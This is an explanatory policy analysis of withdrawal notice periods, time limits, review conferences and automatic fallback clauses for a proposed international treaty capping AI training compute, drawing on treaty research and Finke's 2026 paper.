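Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, collected the notice periods in 619 environmental treaties signed between 1994 and 2014.

| Notice required | Share of treaties |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 months | Just over 25% |
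| Exactly 12 months | About 34% |
| More than 12 months | About 2% |
| None stated | About 36% |

They found that states were more likely to sign treaties with relatively long notice periods. This fits the idea that governments worry more about others leaving than about being unable to leave quickly themselves. But only about a dozen of the treaties required more than a year's notice, so the result rests on few cases. States were also more likely to sign a treaty if its notice period matched those in treaties they had signed before. This would favour a conventional 12-month notice period in an AI agreement.

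Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) studied 86 agreements on a wider range of subjects. According to Peacock and colleagues' summary, notice periods tended to be longer where states had a strong incentive to cheat or free-ride.

Some treaties also have an initial waiting period during which no party can give notice of withdrawal. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Koremenos's finding that long waiting periods are associated with "commitment problems", in which a government may later be tempted to abandon its own policy. A waiting period would suit a government that wanted to bind its successors on AI.

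The Paris Agreement has a three-year waiting period and a one-year notice period for withdrawal. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it couldn't do so until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined, so the country was outside for only 107 days. The clauses delayed the American exit but did less to preserve American policy, since Trump had said in 2017 that his government would immediately stop implementing the agreement's non-binding parts.

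A state can also leave the Paris Agreement by leaving the parent climate convention, which automatically withdraws it from both. If an AI framework convention had the same rule and a shorter notice period than its protocols, states could quickly leave the protocols by leaving the convention.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) finds that one in six withdrawals from international organisations is followed by the organisation's end, but that a single withdrawal is unlikely to be the cause. An AI agreement with only two leading powers would be more fragile, because if either left, the other would have little reason to keep its developers under a cap.

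### Finke's design for ending an AI agreement

Finke's 2026 paper is about when a limit on AI should loosen or end. He assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap training compute, that some state outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, and that no member can physically switch off another's chips. He calls any event that would raise the cap a "relaxation condition".

He judges such conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether advanced AI has become safe to develop. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each government. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, and precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before. He ranks them in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic benefits from it.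 The ranking can change with circumstances. For example, a larger American lead would make accuracy more important and verifiability and precedent less important.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
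| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties specify conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed term is simple, and governments are used to it. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, was to last 15 years, with the option of five-year extensions. But a fixed term would end whether or not AI was safe by then. Developers who expected the cap to end could spend the final year preparing for enormous training runs, so the danger might be greater just after the treaty expired than just before it began.

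Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates highly on accuracy. It would depend on experts judging that the risk had fallen. Governments could ask a council of experts whether unrestricted development would be substantially more likely than continuing the agreement to cause human extinction over the next 25 years. But a government might weigh unemployment or other harms differently from the council, and would resent having to follow its advice.

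Narrower questions would leave less to the experts' opinion. They could ask for AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, models whose workings researchers can fully explain, or a capable model that resists determined misuse. Finke describes one safeguard that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks without anyone getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days, so an expert panel that had relaxed the cap after the first test would soon have been proved wrong.

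#### The four-month notice period

Many arms control treaties let a state leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so the main restraint is that it must give a reason. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

North Korea found a way around the three-month notice period for leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that it had already served the rest of the notice period. Some states still regard it as a party that is breaking the treaty. An AI agreement should say that if a state resumes a suspended withdrawal, the full notice period starts again.

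Finke bases his withdrawal notice period on a scenario in which a non-member that was previously far behind gets enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He assumes the cap roughly matches what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest completed facility of the relevant kind took around 4 months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12, so he recommends 4 months. This is shorter than most treaties require, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's study.

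Whether four months is too long depends heavily on the cap. MIRI's draft sets it at $10^{24}$ FLOPs, and about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of capacity could finish a training run of that size in a month. A non-member might install that many chips in an existing building within weeks, which would make four months too long by Finke's reasoning. He acknowledges that smaller facilities could shorten build times.

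His scenario also focuses more on the danger from outsiders than from the state that leaves. A member could build a data centre during its four months of notice and begin training the day it leaves. The others would be safer if inspections continued throughout the notice period and the departing state couldn't add chips during it.

#### The recommendation

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The members would then have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

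A clause that sets a temporary cap would help governments that agree on a cap now but not on what would make AI safe. Like the ozone convention, it leaves part of the agreement for later, but the members adopt the restrictions first and postpone the conditions for lifting them. A state with a high minimum gets an end date, while a worried state gets at least several years of restraint.

The weak point is the end of year five. If a further extension needs everyone's consent, a state that wants to resume the race can reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that the consent of only some members might be enough to move to the next phase, which would reduce this problem if no single power had a veto. Drafters could also have the cap continue unless a large majority voted to end it. This would protect the cap better but would probably put off states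 that had signed because of the end date.

### Fallback clauses inside the treaty

The default at the end of a term is one example of a fallback that states accept when they join.

#### Thresholds that change automatically

The original Montreal Protocol scheduled a 50% cut in the main ozone-damaging chemicals for the late 1990s unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. This put supporters of a cut in a much stronger position than if they had needed to win a new vote. The parties could also tighten the controls on listed chemicals by a qualified majority vote that bound them all, and they used this power to replace the partial cuts with a complete phase-out.

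A compute cap also needs automatic tightening to keep AI systems at the same level of ability. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOPs would have to fall to about $1.1\times10^{24}$ after two years to allow only the original level. But a three-month training run at the lower cap needs only about 350 H100s. Inspectors would find it even harder to detect than a run at the original cap, so automatic tightening works only as long as verification improves with it.

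A cap could also loosen automatically, for example by a factor of three after each year in which all declared models passed their tests. Governments that want growth would find such a treaty easier to sign, but they would have a strong interest in easy tests.

#### Review conferences

Review conferences let states agree before they know what the right rule is. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years, and in 1995 they used it to extend the treaty indefinitely when its first 25-year term ended. But members failed to agree on a final document at the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and the treaty continued as before.

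Reviewing the terms every five years is too slow for AI, so an agreement might need a review every six months, and an emergency one after a serious incident. It should also specify what happens if states can't agree at a review. States that like the old cap have no reason to compromise if it stays in place, and its opponents have none if it lapses. A modest automatic change, such as a small reduction in the cap, might give both sides some reason to negotiate.

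#### Interim measures

States that insist on verification can start with a weaker obligation and simpler checks while engineers develop better checks. Members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have installed about 300 of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, even though the treaty isn't in force. The network has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced.

An AI agreement could begin with scheduled visits and a chip register, then switch to continuous hardware monitoring in its third year. The clause that sets this switch should make delay unattractive to whichever state prefers weak monitoring. It can do so by keeping the cap on training runs low until the monitors work and raising it afterwards, because developers who want larger runs will then press their own governments to install the monitors. If the cap is loose until the monitors work, the same developers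 will favor delay.

#### Restrictions that return after a breach

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions but let any of the main participants bring them back. After a complaint, the sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

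States relaxing an AI cap from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOPs could include a similar clause. If a member blocked inspectors, the lower cap would return for everyone after 30 days unless most members voted against it. This might persuade a cautious state to accept the relaxation, because restoring the lower cap wouldn't require the violator's consent.

The comparison with sanctions is imperfect because a government can reimpose sanctions but can't undo a training run. A model trained under the higher cap would still exist, and its developer could have copied it to other sites. To have much effect, the clause would have to restrict the use of models trained during the relaxed period, and inspectors would need to have tracked those models. Restoring the lower cap would also punish every state for one state's breach. The violator might even welcome the lower cap if it had finished its model before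 its rivals finished theirs.
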